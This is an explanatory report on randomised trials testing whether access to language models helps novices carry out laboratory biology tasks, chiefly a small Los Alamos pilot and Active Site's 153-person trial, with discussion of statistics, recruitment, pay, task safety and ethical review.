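# Randomised trials of whether AI help lets novices do laboratory biology

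## What is an uplift trial, and why run one in a laboratory?

An uplift trial measures how much an AI system helps people do something. Researchers recruit volunteers, randomly choose which of them get the AI system, give everyone the same tasks and compare the groups' results. The systems in this report are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists programming, legal work and customer service among the fields where researchers have used this design.

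In biology, the question also matters for security. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that a lack of skill stops untrained people more often than a lack of knowledge does. If a chatbot could supply the skill, it might help a student finish a project, but it might also help someone with harmful aims. Their small pilot put ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research site, in a wet lab, where people handle physical biological materials. A research group called Active Site ran the largest public trial of this kind, in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

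### Why a trial needs a comparison group

Suppose a company gives fifty beginners a laboratory bench and a language model, and fifteen of them finish the task. That result doesn't show how much the model helped, because some of the fifteen would have finished with just a search engine and a few instructional videos. Testing the same people before and after they get the model doesn't solve the problem either, because beginners improve over weeks of handling the equipment, and that improvement would be mistaken for an effect of the model. Researchers need a second group, as similar to the first as possible, who do the same work over the same period without the model.

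Uplift is how much access to an AI system improves what people achieve, relative to a stated comparison. A model might offer a large uplift over a textbook and none over a search engine. One of the 16 practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed said that trials of the coding assistant Copilot compare it with programmers' earlier tools, which already completed lines of code for them. Safety tests usually use basic internet access as the comparison, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) justifies this choice on the grounds that the risk from a model lies in what it adds to the resources people already have.

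Novices' success with a model is hard to interpret without a comparison group. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* mentions internal studies in which novices with a language model could succeed at hard wet-lab tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The institute has long experience of testing models, and there is no reason to doubt the observation. But the report gives no success rate for novices who had only the internet, so the observation does not establish uplift. The link between use and success is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the novices who used the model most may have been the most motivated.

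### Reading a result: an invented example

In a simple uplift trial, 100 beginners might attempt the same task. A computer randomly assigns 50 to each of two groups, called arms. People in the internet-only arm may use ordinary online resources but no language models, while those in the AI arm may use both. Because the assignment ignores who people are, it spreads traits such as dexterity, patience and past study of biology across both arms, along with traits that nobody thought to measure. No single assignment balances the arms perfectly, and most of the statistics in a trial exist to account for the remaining imbalance.

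Before the work begins, the researchers also name the primary outcome, the one result on which they will base their main conclusion. Here it is whether a participant finishes the task by the end of the study. Naming only one matters because a team that measures twenty unrelated things, and accepts a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm on each, can expect about one false alarm.

At the end, 10 of the 50 people in the internet-only arm have finished, so the base rate is 20%. In the AI arm, 15 of 50 have finished, or 30%. The risk difference is the AI arm's rate minus the base rate, which is 10 percentage points. The risk ratio is the AI arm's rate divided by the base rate, which is 1.5. ("Risk" comes from medicine, where the outcome is usually an illness; in these trials it means the chance of success.) Readers need both numbers because a risk ratio of 1.5 also describes a rise from 2% to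 3%, which is one extra success per hundred people, compared with ten per hundred in the invented trial.

The gap could be due to chance. If the model made no difference, the same 25 people would have finished whichever arm they were in, and random assignment would still have put 15 or more of them in the AI arm about 18% of the time. The P value is therefore 0.18, which is the probability of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI had no effect. This is the one-sided version, which counts only results in AI's favour. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when P is below 0.05, and this one is not. That doesn't mean that the model is useless, or that there is an 18% chance that it is, because the P value is calculated by assuming no effect and doesn't measure whether that assumption is true.

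The confidence interval is more informative. The method for calculating a 95% confidence interval would capture the true value in about 95% of many repetitions of the same trial. For the invented risk ratio of 1.5, the interval runs from roughly 0.75 to 3.0, so the data are compatible with a model that cuts the success rate by a quarter and with one that triples it. Ten times as many participants, succeeding at the same rates, would narrow the range to about 1.2 to 1.9. Real trials also produce wide intervals. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the Active Site trial's primary result as a risk ratio of 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62 and a P value of 0.759.

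### Rival meanings of "uplift"

Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards, compares four usages. RAND, an American policy research institute, has used it for any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK institute ties uplift studies to the question of how bad actors might use AI to do harm in the real world. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, focuses similarly on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but does not define the term by method. According to the paper, OpenAI seldom uses the term, and uses it to mean a change in performance from one version of a model to the next, but OpenAI's 2024 biology study also reports "uplift" in the accuracy of people who had its GPT-4 model.

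Another objection to the word "uplift" is that it implies AI helps. Paskov and colleagues call "human uplift study" a misnomer because some of these studies find that people do no better with AI. *Principles and Guidelines* prefers "treatment effect", which doesn't imply a direction. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift is too loosely defined to measure until researchers specify a threat model, which describes who the imagined actor is, what they want and what resources they have. For a lone amateur, uplift might mean completing the procedure at all. If the actor needs a certain quantity of a product, the test would be stricter and researchers would measure yield.

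This report uses "uplift" in the broad sense, which is the useful one for a trial. Uplift can be zero, or negative if the AI arm does worse. The term implies nothing about anyone's intentions. It refers to the effect of having access to AI, whether or not participants use it, so someone who is given a language model and ignores it still belongs to the AI arm. People choose for themselves how much to use a model, so comparing heavy users with everyone else would lose the benefit of randomisation. A complete claim of uplift has to specify the people, the task, the AI system, the comparison and the length of the study, much as the reporting template in *Principles and Guidelines* requires.

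### Why benchmarks stopped ruling out risk

Testing a language model with a trial is slower than using a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or short computer tasks that the model attempts on its own and that a program or an expert marks. The same questions can be reused for every new model, whereas a trial needs new volunteers each time. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that this makes a reviewer's request to "try model X" close to impossible to meet.

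Until early 2025, benchmarks also supported the safety argument that AI models were unlikely to be good tutors for novices because they knew less about laboratory work than working biologists did. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, notes in an essay on the Active Site trial that OpenAI's o3 model then outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties.

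Models have also outscored experts on the UK institute's tests. People with doctorates or equivalent experience score 38% on its open-ended biology questions. Models passed that score at the beginning of 2024 and have since beaten it by up to 60%. On the institute's questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong, human experts score 44%. The first model passed them in mid-2024, and by late 2025 the best models scored almost 90% higher than the experts. Models did not pass experts on questions with photographs until mid-2025.

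A poor benchmark score was some reason to think that a model could not teach laboratory work, but a high score doesn't settle whether it can. The METR essay concludes that benchmarks can no longer clearly rule this ability out, and that trials have to check what the scores mean in practice. Its writer helped to run the Active Site trial and so has a stake in the method, but the reasoning holds regardless.

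### What a written test leaves out

The first studies to test people gave them only written work. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a RAND study, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 15 three-person teams play attackers, some with a language model and some with the internet alone. Experts scored the feasibility of the teams' written plans on a nine-point scale, and access to the model made no statistically significant difference to the scores. OpenAI's study, also from January 2024, gave written tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. With GPT-4, accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 among the biologists and by 0.25 among the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Critics replied that the gains would have been significant without a statistical correction that OpenAI applied. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*,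 observed that the RAND study had tested planning and OpenAI's had tested access to information, but neither had tested whether anyone could make anything. OpenAI had acknowledged this limitation itself.

Later results from written tasks were stronger. The UK institute found that non-experts with leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group using the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are successes divided by failures, so this does not mean that the success rate was 4.7 times as high. If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, for example, odds 4.7 times as high would mean a success rate of 54%, or 2.7 times the base rate. The effect is still large, and the whole interval is well above 1, the value that would mean no difference between the groups.

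Someone still has to carry out the protocol, and Hong and colleagues point out that biology benchmarks test only factual knowledge and short tasks in orderly digital settings. They don't measure tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is hard to put into words and that people mostly learn by doing or by watching someone else. Using equipment is the clearest example. While Romero-Severson and colleagues were preparing their pilot, they tried a version of ChatGPT that could work with video and speech, and it frequently gave volunteers instructions to press a red button on machines that had no red button. An experienced technician would ignore this advice, but a beginner can't tell whether it is wrong or the button is somewhere on the back of the machine. Switching to a different model that worked in text seemed to fix the problem, though volunteers complained about having to dig through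 its long answers.

Judging by eye is hard to test, even with photographs, because the person who set the question has already picked an image that shows the problem. At the bench, a novice must first notice that something looks odd, then decide that it matters and get a picture that shows it. Dealing with mistakes is hard to test for a similar reason. Someone answering a troubleshooting question is told that the experiment has failed and given the relevant facts, but a novice in the laboratory may learn of a failure days after causing it, with no idea which of many small actions to report, and must then find the time and the nerve to start again.

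The result of a trial therefore depends heavily on what the novices think to ask. Researchers call drawing out a model's capabilities elicitation. On a benchmark, specialists have done most of it in advance by writing good questions, whereas participants in a trial have to do it themselves. METR's essay describes a trial's result as the combined effect of what the model can do and how well people can use it. Romero-Severson and colleagues use "real uplift" only for practical gains like these, to distinguish them from gains in knowledge.

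Some specialists think the emphasis on know-how breeds false confidence. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also for RAND, argue that current models can already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon, and they want better benchmarks that cover the key elements of success. They may be right about the guidance, but whether untrained people can act on it is a separate question. A wet-lab trial with an internet-only arm can test this directly, using harmless tasks as stand-ins.

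## Which laboratory trials have been run, and what did they find?

Four organisations have reported studies in which novices did laboratory work with a language model: Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, Los Alamos National Laboratory and Active Site. Anthropic and the UK institute published only a few sentences each about their studies. Los Alamos and Active Site published full accounts, but Los Alamos studied ten people and Active Site 153, so most of the public evidence comes from Active Site's trial. It found no significant gain on its primary outcome, although the group with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks.

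### Two brief reports

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes the earliest of these trials, which dates from 2024. Eight people attempted basic laboratory procedures, some with a version of Claude and the others with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but noted that everyone in both groups did surprisingly well on every task.

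The high base rate limits what we can conclude from the null result. If nine out of ten people succeed with a search engine, even a perfect tutor can add only one more success in ten, and a trial of eight people is too small to detect that. Anthropic calls the pilot weak evidence about uplift either way, but it did draw the lesson that tacit knowledge may hold novices back less than many people had suggested. The procedures were fairly basic, as the company says, so that lesson may not extend to work that takes weeks and can go wrong at many steps.

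Anthropic then co-sponsored a larger study, the Active Site trial, through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI companies. The Forum and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, were among the trial's funders, so companies whose models were being tested helped pay for it. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

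In internal studies by the UK AI Security Institute, novices with a language model succeeded at hard wet-lab tasks. These studies are harder to use as evidence because the institute does not give the number of participants, describe the tasks, or report a success rate for people with only the internet. The institute also tried some AI-written protocols in a real laboratory, but it did so to check the scores it had given them on paper, and a protocol that works for trained people can still be too difficult for a beginner. The institute says it hopes to publish more of this research.

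### The Los Alamos pilot

Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a wet lab and randomly assigned five to each arm. The AI arm had the internet and ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering. The researchers encouraged participants in this arm to use "deep research", a mode that searches many sources and writes a long report.

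The task took three days. Participants had to put a supplied piece of DNA into bacteria, grow the bacteria and get them to make a particular protein, and then prepare a sample for analysis. Each day's work depended on the day before. Participants worked separately, with an observer present, and anyone who failed could try a second time.

| Stage | Internet-only arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Passed day one, first attempt | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
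| Passed day two, first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Passed day three, first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The first attempt looks encouraging for AI, with three finishers against one. Most of the difference arose on the second day, when three of the four internet-only participants still in the running failed. Second attempts then narrowed the gap to a single person. (The paper's text mentions one additional internet-only success at this stage, but its table of individual results shows two, which is also the number needed to reach the total of three.)

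The researchers had defined success as detecting the protein the bacteria were meant to make, using mass spectrometry, a technique that identifies molecules by their mass. One participant in each arm finished the steps but failed this check, which leaves two confirmed successes against three. On first attempts, the count falls from one against three to one against two.

Gaps of this size arise easily by chance. If ChatGPT made no difference, results at least this favourable to AI would still occur about 26% of the time for the first attempt and 50% of the time after two attempts.

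Staff help makes the comparison harder to interpret. An expert offered help when volunteers said they were stuck, because the researchers wanted everyone to get through as much of the procedure as possible. An expert also gave brief guidance before a second attempt. This help probably raised the success rate in both arms. Only the AI arm could benefit from help with writing another prompt, so its result reflects ChatGPT used with an expert available.

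The second attempts also seem to have started at different points. Two internet-only participants who had failed on day two have no entry for day one of their second attempt and seem to have resumed where they left off. One of them finished. Both AI-arm participants who had failed on day two repeated day one, as did a third internet-only participant. The first attempt is therefore the fairer comparison, although participants could get help then too.

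Romero-Severson and colleagues ran the pilot to find out whether uplift could be measured in a laboratory, and they concluded that it could. They describe the results as consistent with uplift, but the results are also consistent with no effect. The team thought the task had been too easy, since people without AI mostly managed it, but qualified this judgement because staff had helped participants.

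### How the Active Site trial worked

Active Site, a research non-profit formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, ran its trial from 26 June to 22 August 2025 in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to the internet-only arm and 77 to the AI arm. Each person had up to 156 hours to work on the tasks, in 39 four-hour sessions held five days a week. The AI arm could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

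Participants received goals and had to find the methods themselves. Staff gave them safety training and, before random assignment, a four-hour introduction to using language models, but taught them nothing about the equipment or procedures. Participants chose their materials from an inventory that included things they didn't need, and they could attempt each task as often as they liked.

There were five tasks:

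- **Pipetting**, a warm-up, meant measuring out very small volumes of liquid accurately.
- **Cell culture** meant keeping human cells alive and multiplying over several generations.
- **Assembling DNA** meant joining supplied fragments into two specified molecules.
- **Producing a harmless virus** meant getting cells to make a virus that cannot reproduce by itself.
- **Measuring RNA** meant working out how much of a particular RNA molecule was in a sample.

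Everyone began with pipetting, but people who were still failing after ten days could move on. After that, participants could work on several tasks at once. The virus task was open only to those who had succeeded at cell culture, and the RNA task opened in session 23 of 39.

The primary outcome was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Hong and colleagues chose these because together they model the main path from a known genetic sequence to a virus. Active Site explains in its summary of the trial that failing at any one of them would stop a real attempt.

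The three tasks were separate, rather than steps in a single project. The organisers supplied the DNA for the virus task, so someone who had failed to assemble any could still produce the virus. They also simplified some of the work, bought the materials and set up the laboratory. Hong and colleagues therefore warn that success does not show that a person could run such a project alone.

### The primary outcome

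Five of the 76 people in the internet-only arm (6.6%) and four of the 77 in the AI arm (5.2%) succeeded at all three core tasks. These counts give the risk ratio of 0.79 (interval 0.24 to 2.62) from the first section. The P value of 0.759 is high because the test was one-sided and the AI arm did slightly worse, so it is not evidence that the arms were equal.

The trial's estimate of the ratio of success rates seems to settle very little, because the interval runs from AI help cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The risk difference is more informative. It was minus 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from minus 9.9 to plus 6.9, so the data fit poorly with a gain of much more than seven extra successes per hundred novices. The researchers had planned the trial around a gain of about 22 per hundred.

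Both intervals describe the same nine people. When successes are rare, a few more or fewer successes can double or halve the ratio while hardly changing the difference. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large absolute gain, at least for novices like these with mid-2025 models and eight weeks to work, but it provides little evidence on whether AI gave a small gain or none.

### Results for each task

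Active Site gives a rounded success rate for each task, and Hong and colleagues give the differences and ratios between the arms. Together, these figures are enough to calculate how many people succeeded. The table covers everyone who was randomised (the full analysis set) and gives 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | Internet-only arm (76 people) | AI arm (77 people) | Difference in percentage points (interval) | Risk ratio (interval) | P value |
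|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 59 (77.6%) | 63 (81.8%) | +4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 42 (55.3%) | 53 (68.8%) | +13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| Assembling DNA | 14 (18.4%) | 12 (15.6%) | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 9 (11.8%) | 14 (18.2%) | +6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
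| Measuring RNA | 5 (6.6%) | 8 (10.4%) | +3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |
| All three core tasks (primary outcome) | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |

The AI arm did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences is statistically significant. Leading on four tasks is itself only weak evidence of a benefit. If AI had no effect and each task were an independent coin toss, the AI arm would still lead on at least four of the five about 19% of the time. The tasks were also not independent, because the same people attempted all of them. If one arm happened to get more of the able or persistent people, it would tend to lead on several tasks at once.

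The AI arm led on two of the three core tasks but still came out behind on the primary outcome. Only people who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt the virus task, so anyone who both produced the virus and assembled the DNA met the primary outcome. Four of the 14 people who produced the virus in the AI arm also assembled the DNA, compared with five of the nine in the internet-only arm. If two more of the AI arm's virus producers had assembled the DNA, that arm would have come out ahead.

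Active Site argues that the individual tasks show differences more clearly because their success rates are closer to 50%. This is a good argument for cell culture, where both arms had success rates near 50%. It doesn't apply to the DNA, virus and RNA tasks, on which fewer than one in five people in each arm succeeded. The risk ratios for the virus and RNA tasks, about 1.5, look larger than the one for cell culture, but they rest on differences of five and three people, and their intervals extend well below 1.

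Cell culture shows the strongest evidence of a real effect. Eleven more people succeeded in the AI arm, and the interval for the difference only just includes zero. The AI arm also succeeded about six days earlier on average, in a calculation that includes people who never succeeded (P = 0.02), and made a median of three attempts instead of four. These results add some support, but less than they seem to, because an arm with more successes will usually also have earlier ones. Timing is also an imperfect measure of speed when people divide their time among several tasks. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in timing on the primary outcome or the later tasks.

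Cell culture depends on careful handling and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, skills people traditionally learn from a mentor. More than half of the internet-only arm succeeded at it without a mentor, which fits Anthropic's impression from its much smaller pilot. But more than four in five people in each arm failed to assemble the DNA, a task that begins with choosing the right fragments from a list, so difficulty with physical skills alone doesn't explain where novices got stuck.

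Comparisons between tasks need some caution because participants chose what to work on, some tasks opened later than others, and the virus task admitted only people who had already succeeded at another. Someone who didn't succeed at measuring RNA may have lacked the ability, run out of time or preferred to keep trying something else. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore cannot cleanly isolate the effect of AI on any single task. Participants in the AI arm also tended to get further through the intermediate steps, which success rates for whole tasks don't measure.

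### Dropouts and the per-protocol result

Of the 153 people randomised, 128 (84%) attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, which is good attendance for a study that took up half of every working day for eight weeks. Twelve people in the internet-only arm and 13 in the AI arm left early or missed too many sessions, leaving 64 in each arm.

The main analysis included all 153 participants to preserve the benefit of randomisation. The 77 people in the AI arm included two who withdrew within 48 hours without using a language model.

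Hong and colleagues also analysed the per-protocol set, the participants who met the attendance and engagement rules. The primary outcome barely changed (risk ratio 0.80). For cell culture, however, 62.5% of the internet-only arm (40 of 64) and 79.7% of the AI arm (51 of 64) succeeded, and the P value fell to 0.025. This is the only significant difference in success rates on any task in either analysis.

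The P value is lower because the AI arm still had 11 more successes than the internet-only arm, while the total number of failures fell. The AI arm had 53 successes against 42 among all 153 participants, and 51 against 40 among the 128. Leaving out the 25 people with poor attendance removed 21 failures but only four successes, two from each arm.

Whether it was fair to remove those failures depends on why people stopped coming, and the reasons may have differed between the arms despite random assignment. Suppose some people in the AI arm gave up when the model's advice kept failing, while equally weak participants in the internet-only arm blamed themselves and carried on. The per-protocol analysis would then exclude weak participants from the AI arm but keep them in the other, making AI look more helpful than it was. The opposite could also happen. Equal numbers of dropouts are reassuring,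 but they don't show that the same kinds of people dropped out. An independent committee decided who qualified without knowing which arm each person was in, which guards against favouritism in applying the rules but doesn't correct for different reasons for dropping out.

A second weakness is that participants could also qualify for the analysis by succeeding at all five tasks before the end, whatever their attendance, so entry depended partly on the result being analysed. This probably mattered little, since Hong and colleagues report that all 128 met the attendance rule.

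The trial had four secondary outcomes, success at each task after the warm-up, and the researchers did not make the significance threshold stricter to account for multiple tests. They argue that each task measures a different skill, so a correction would be too conservative. That is reasonable if the question is about cell culture in particular, but a reader who uses the one significant task to judge whether AI helps in general does need a correction. The simplest method divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.0125, and the task's P value of 0.025 does not meet it. The result is also fragile, because moving one success from the AI arm to the internet-only arm would have raised the P value to about 0.06.

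The per-protocol analysis is still useful for estimating how much AI helped the participants who kept attending, and a determined amateur may be more like them than like those who left. But the comparison of all participants (55.3% against 68.8%, P = 0.059) gives a better estimate of the effect of access to AI. It suggests a moderate benefit for cell culture but does not establish one.

### Since February 2026

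No new wet-lab trial comparing novices with and without language models appears to have been published between the Active Site paper in February 2026 and early December. The human trials in AI companies' system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models) still test written plans.

The closest thing to an update is a later analysis of the Active Site participants' conversations with the models. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND did the analysis, which Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) report in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They found that the models often gave incorrect advice. An accompanying illustration shows a mid-2025 model recommending the wrong DNA fragments and a 2026 model recommending the right ones. Assembling DNA was the one task on which the AI arm did worse, so better advice there could plausibly change the primary outcome. Nobody has yet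 tested this by giving a newer model to novices at a bench.

According to METR's essay, trials are scarce more because few people can run them than because of a lack of money. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million the essay gives for LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions for AI models. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year, designing and piloting tasks, obtaining ethical approval and recruiting participants. Four new frontier models came out while the trial itself was under way. The essay proposes running such trials about twice a year, with several models in each, since adding a model is straightforward once the participants are in place. Active Site has said it intends to repeat its trial.

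## Who should take part, and which tasks should they attempt?

Researchers have to define "novice" before recruiting anyone. Hong and colleagues accepted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in cell culture, DNA assembly or RNA measurement. Applicants also had to be available for all eight weeks, read English well enough to follow written safety instructions, complete the safety training and agree to be randomly assigned to an arm of the trial.

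The two-week rule counts time at the bench and ignores reading and lectures, so a third-year biology student who has done little practical work qualifies, while a historian who once spent a month growing cells doesn't. The rule suits a trial of practical skill, but it also admits people who already know the vocabulary, which helps them both search the web and question a language model.

Other researchers define novices differently. Romero-Severson and colleagues allowed no wet-lab experience at all. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of computer-based work, relied on participants' own descriptions of their backgrounds. It included 10 people from subjects such as English and philosophy, and 47 with programming experience and a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). Some had experience of testing language models or writing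 prompts, so they were novices in biology but not in AI. For another study, of written protocols, the recruitment company Mercor advertised for STEM graduates from outside biology with no wet-lab experience and no postgraduate degree (*STEM Uplift Trials ($40/h)*). Because these definitions differ so much, a base rate from one study is a poor guide to what to expect in another.

### Who enrolled

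Active Site also surveyed participants' biology experience, scoring it out of 30, with up to six points for each of the five tasks. About 84% scored 10 or less. The average score was 4.4 in the internet-only arm and 5.0 in the AI arm, and roughly half of that came from pipetting. Average scores for cell culture, assembling DNA and producing a virus were each below one point.

These scores are self-reported, and participants had little reason to mention earlier lab experience, such as an internship, because the paid places were for beginners. They also filled in the survey at the fifth session, after random assignment and several days of pipetting practice, and the practice may have raised their pipetting scores. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends collecting such data before assignment, so that neither the arm nor the work can influence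 the answers. The two arms had similar scores, so these problems probably had little effect on the comparison between them.

Undergraduates made up 81% of the participants, and the average age in each arm was 23 or 24. Half came from biological fields and about a third from other STEM subjects. Hong and colleagues say the remaining 18% came from the humanities or other disciplines, but their table of participants' backgrounds lists only nine people (6%) outside STEM. By chance, 15 people in the AI arm already had a bachelor's or master's degree, compared with seven in the internet-only arm.

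The participants were also unusually good at abstract reasoning. The 127 who took a pattern recognition test at the end of the trial averaged about 115, higher than roughly five in six people in the general population, whose average is 100. For cell culture, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 1.9 times the odds of success (interval 1.2 to 2.9). Prior biology experience made no detectable difference (odds ratio 1.02, interval 0.72 to 1.43), though nearly everyone had so little of it that there was not much to compare. Researchers who want to recruit ordinary novices should therefore pay at least as much attention to general ability as to laboratory experience.

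### Are students a good stand-in?

Active Site's sample is close to ideal for a university that wants to know whether chatbots help its students learn bench skills. Biosecurity researchers, however, need to know about amateurs who intend harm, and they cannot recruit a sample of such people. Romero-Severson and colleagues think a truly representative group is probably impossible. They would rather have researchers record each participant's characteristics in detail and study how different people use AI. A mixed group helps with this, but it has to be larger.

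*Principles and Guidelines* asks researchers to define the population they care about and report how their sample compares with it. For this trial, that comparison can only be made by reasoning. Bright students, half of them from biological fields, would probably succeed more often than the average amateur in either arm, so the trial's success rates are likely to be higher than the general public's would be. The effect on uplift is harder to predict, because able people may get more out of a model or may need it less.

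Hong and colleagues checked whether the effect of AI on cell culture varied with reasoning ability, prior biology experience or prior experience with language models, and found no clear sign that it did (P values of 0.90, 0.27 and 0.12). But according to *Principles and Guidelines*, such a comparison needs about four times as many participants as a comparison of the two arms, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference. Its result applies most directly to able, college-educated beginners. The trial did not include experts, and METR points out that they would be harder to recruit and their success harder to define.

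Active Site has since recruited more widely. *Research Protocol Technician*, its job advertisement for an eight-week round in the summer of 2026, kept the two-week limit and specified that internships and laboratory classes count towards it. Applicants needed to have, or be studying for, a bachelor's degree in any subject, and people with advanced degrees could apply unless their field was biology or chemistry. Active Site also advertised places for humanities and social science graduates. A further round ran from 24 September to 20 November, according to Active Site's autumn advertisement. These rounds could show whether a participant's subject matters, but they still exclude people who never went to college.

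### Pay and motivation

Participants in the 2025 trial received an hourly wage and a completion bonus, but Hong and colleagues don't give the amounts. In May 2025 the trial's recruiters offered $333.33 a week and a $1,000 completion bonus, a total of $5,000 over twelve weeks (Mercor's *Chemistry Specialist*). The trial was shorter than twelve weeks, so the final sums may have differed. For the summer 2026 round, Active Site offered $26.25 an hour, or about $4,200 over eight weeks, plus a bonus of $230 to $2,400. The advertisement doesn't include the criteria for setting the bonus.

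How much participants are paid affects the trial's results less than which behaviour the payment rewards. An hourly wage rewards turning up and a completion bonus rewards staying to the end, so both probably helped to keep attendance high. But neither gives participants much reason to repeat a tedious procedure for the sixth time, as someone who badly wanted the product would.

A large bonus for success would bring participants closer to that kind of determination, and Romero-Severson and colleagues consider offering one. They warn that it could attract people who care mainly about the money, and that it must not be large enough to be coercive or to make people feel indebted. In a laboratory, a bonus for success would also give participants a reason to hide mistakes, copy a neighbour or hurry through safety steps.

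Weak motivation can change the size of the uplift, although the comparison between the arms is still fair because both get the same pay. More determined people might eventually find the right video without AI, which would narrow the gap, or they might keep questioning a model until they got something useful, which would widen it. Researchers could test this by offering a success bonus to a random half of each arm, but they would need a much larger trial to tell whether the bonus changed the effect of AI.

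Access to AI may make people work harder. *Principles and Guidelines* treats this as a possible distortion and recommends logging effort. In the Active Site trial, the two arms reported similar effort throughout. If the AI arm had worked harder, adjusting for effort would have been wrong, because encouraging an amateur to keep going is one way a chatbot might help.

The 2025 recruitment notice also asked applicants to have a grade average above 3.5 and no convictions or academic disciplinary record. Such checks are sensible when strangers are about to learn laboratory skills, but they select for conscientious people. Hong and colleagues' published eligibility criteria include neither requirement.

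### Safe tasks and ethical review

Romero-Severson and colleagues consider choosing the task the main technical obstacle to measuring uplift. They want a task to be safe, resolving, representative, segmented and objective, in that order of importance.

A task is safe, in their sense, if it uses nothing hazardous and no likely mistake could produce anything hazardous. They would reject a task with two harmless materials that become dangerous when mixed, even if the instructions never call for mixing them, because beginners do things nobody planned for.

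Active Site's tasks meet this standard well. The virus cannot reproduce by itself and does not cause disease, the human cells had tested negative for human pathogens, and the bacteria were a harmless laboratory strain. The organisers also kept the tasks biologically unconnected. Participants made the virus from DNA supplied to them, and the RNA they measured was unrelated to the virus. Completing all five tasks therefore did not amount to a working project with a dangerous organism.

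Two committees approved the trial. An institutional review board reviewed it as research on human subjects, which covers matters such as consent and the treatment of volunteers, and a biosafety committee reviewed the laboratory work. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend formal ethics review even where the law does not require it, partly because it gives the research legitimacy. Active Site also had an advisory board of ten experts, who assessed the risks of publishing the results and authorised publication. Two of the ten represented funders, one of them the AI companies' industry association. There is no sign that they interfered, but a board that decides on publication would be more credible without funders' representatives.

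Participants could withdraw at any time and keep their pay for the hours they had worked, but a completion bonus gives someone who wants to leave in week seven a financial reason to stay. Review boards accept modest bonuses, and there is a reason to offer one, since a trial that loses half its participants wastes the time of the rest. The size of the bonus should still be chosen on ethical as well as scientific grounds.

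Supervision also affects both safety and measurement. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a trial in which trained safety officers watched participants continuously, but staff gave no technical help. At Los Alamos, experts helped volunteers who were stuck, which made the result harder to interpret. Romero-Severson and colleagues now advise giving observers a clear standard for when to intervene.

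### How hard should a task be?

A task is "resolving" if few or none of the people without AI can complete it. When most of them can, AI can't raise the success rate much, which is why Romero-Severson and colleagues judged their own task too easy.

By this criterion, Active Site's primary outcome was excellent, because only 7% of the internet-only arm succeeded at all three core tasks, which left plenty of room for improvement. Pipetting was a poor choice, because 78% of that arm succeeded at it. Cell culture was in between, at 55%.

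A very hard task yields very few successes, which leaves a trial with little power to detect anything but a large gain. The criterion covers only the people without AI, but some people with AI must also be able to finish. If nobody in either arm finishes, the result is the same whether the model was useless or helped people complete nine tenths of the task.

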